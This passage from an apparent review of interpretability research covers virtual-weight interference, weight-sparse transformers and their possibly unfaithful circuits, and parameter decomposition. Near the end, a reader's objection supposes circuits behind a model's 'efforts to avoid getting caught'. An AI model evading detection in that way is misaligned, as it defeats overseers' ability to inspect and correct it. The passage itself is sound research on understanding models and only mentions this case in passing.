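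$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. If $w$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 1, the effectiveness is 0.005 when $p_j$ is 0.5, but only 0.000002 when $p_j$ is 0.0001. A large virtual weight therefore does very little if the rest of the model has already ruled the token out.

A link's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, and its unit is the nat. An extra 0.01 nats means that the correct token's probability falls by about 1% of its value. For a direct link to output token $j$, removal changes the loss by

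$$\Delta \ell = \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is correct}).$$

Suppose $sw$ is 1 and $p_j$ is 0.01. Removing the link raises the loss by 0.99 nats when $j$ is correct and lowers it by 0.006 nats when $j$ is incorrect. If these values were typical, the link would help overall as long as $j$ was correct more than about 0.6% of the time.

Turner and colleagues studied how the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" has to follow "IN". Of all the direct links from "IN", the one to "utions" has the largest virtual weight, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the link is harmful whenever it affects the output. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective links from "IN". When they sorted the links by effectiveness instead, "T" came first and "E" second. This is strong evidence of interference because the link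 joins two ordinary tokens, so a badly learned feature can't explain it.

Large virtual weights are misleading for some features but not for others. The largest ones for a feature that responds to Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful, but the largest ones for a feature that responds to the ends of French words promote Arabic script and are useless or harmful.

Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition. One feature is active on newlines in code, and its largest positive weights come from token positions. But the positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Some of the feature's most effective links are negative links from other kinds of white space. These links keep the feature off where the input from attention would otherwise switch it on.

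### How many links are left

In a sample of 1,111 links, the most effective ones were all helpful. Within each type of link, the most effective helpful link was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among the less effective links, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. Turner and colleagues then removed links from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

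| Share of links removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much more damage. But even removing the least effective 85% left about 50 million links, far too many to read. Keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, made the predictions much worse.

A more accurate score probably wouldn't make the list much shorter. Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen links over a billion tokens, and 47.6% had a positive average. Extrapolating from only the links whose average was clearly above zero still gives tens of millions of helpful links in the whole model.

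Most of these links help very little. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the links, or 8 million, while keeping 99% would take about 14%, or 45 million. The 8 million estimate is rough because it rests on fewer than 200 of the sampled links and assumes that the effects of separate links add up. Even 8 million links would be almost three times the model's parameter count.

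Larger models also send many features through a narrow residual stream, so they very likely contain interference weights too. But the percentages may not carry over, because the tiny model has a single layer and no normalisation, and it was still improving when its training stopped. In a deeper model, the effect of a link also depends on what later layers do with it. Measuring every link would also be impractical, since the 30 million features in Haiku's largest dictionary could form up to 450 trillion pairs. Turner and colleagues say researchers will need substitutes that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

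The experiment doesn't rule out a short general description of large models, because the same computation can need many links between one set of units and few between another. If a model treats all French words alike in some respect, one link from a "French" unit could replace thousands of links from separate tokens. Turner and colleagues think better units are more likely to lead to a readable model than better ways of scoring links.

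### Models trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models to have few connections, rather than removing links from a finished model. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

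They trained the models on Python code and tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the other neuron's value to the end of the string.

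The circuit for closing nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. Two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake. Correctly predicting how the whole model would behave on new inputs is good evidence for the explanation.

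Reading these models without a particular task in mind would be harder, since the six main channels in the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect such models to reach the frontier.

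To study ordinary models, the researchers have therefore started training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons in code had a weaker effect. Both tests used the same four-layer model and signals they had picked by hand.

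### Small circuits can mislead

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the results were mixed on a third. The circuits looked interpretable, yet several tests suggested they misrepresented the models they came from.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female names. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, even though the model had no reason to learn this rule. The circuit for the real task of predicting "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

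Another test used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. On those prompts, a circuit can succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both people have the same gender, only the first method works. The full model gave the right pronoun about 81% of the time in these same-gender cases, but many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always gave the wrong one.

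Drori attributes the problem to the method used to find circuits rather than to sparse training. The method looks for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, and a node's role can change once the rest of the network is removed. In one circuit, a node tracked the gender of the first name, but it didn't do so in the full model. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. The criticism may therefore apply less to Gao and colleagues' original circuits, but small size and high accuracy aren't enough to validate them.

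*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids this problem by examining single weights instead of searching for circuits. It tests sparse models from both groups and finds that a substantial fraction of their non-zero weights are interpretable, far more than in an ordinary model. This supports sparse training, although understanding single weights doesn't show how they work together.

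### Splitting up a model's weights

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary models and takes pieces of the weights as its units. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements for these pieces. They must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

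$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

For an input $x$, component $c$ contributes $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$. It reads how far $x$ points along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. If $x$ is at right angles to $v_c$, the component contributes nothing. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The difficulty is deciding which components the model needs for a given input. Suppose two components add +3 and −3 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, which wrongly suggests that the model needs neither, but removing only one changes it. The 2025 method tested random combinations of full and partial removals. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations that disrupt the output most, and train the components so that even these removals leave it nearly unchanged. They argue that this stricter test makes it possible to combine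 explanations of single inputs into a global one.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which they decomposed 28 million. Under standard training, the method balanced accuracy against the number of active units better than transcoders did, with less splitting. Its components were about as interpretable as transcoder features.

The method also works on attention, which transcoders do not cover. Many components span several attention heads. For example, one component of the query weights and one of the key weights capture the general behavior of attending to the previous token. Another pair detects "it" together with verbs such as "is".

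Because the components are parts of the model's own weights, researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed how the model predicts emotions by rewriting some of its weights by hand. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports that changing one number, the strength of a component related to German, destroyed a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German text.

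The developers themselves ran the comparison with transcoders, and their model is tiny by current standards. They consider the method more or less ready for larger models, but this test doesn't show that it will work on them. One reader of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objected that the method seems to rely on components mattering on only a few tokens, while some circuits, such as those behind a model's efforts to avoid getting caught, might be active much more often. A developer replied that the method had found the components for attending to the previous token, which are in use on almost every token. But the developer conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

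Parameter decomposition doesn't remove interference either. Turner and colleagues point out that components in different layers also have virtual weights between them, and they expect similar kinds of interference there. Reading a general mechanism from the components will still require working out which of those weights matter.
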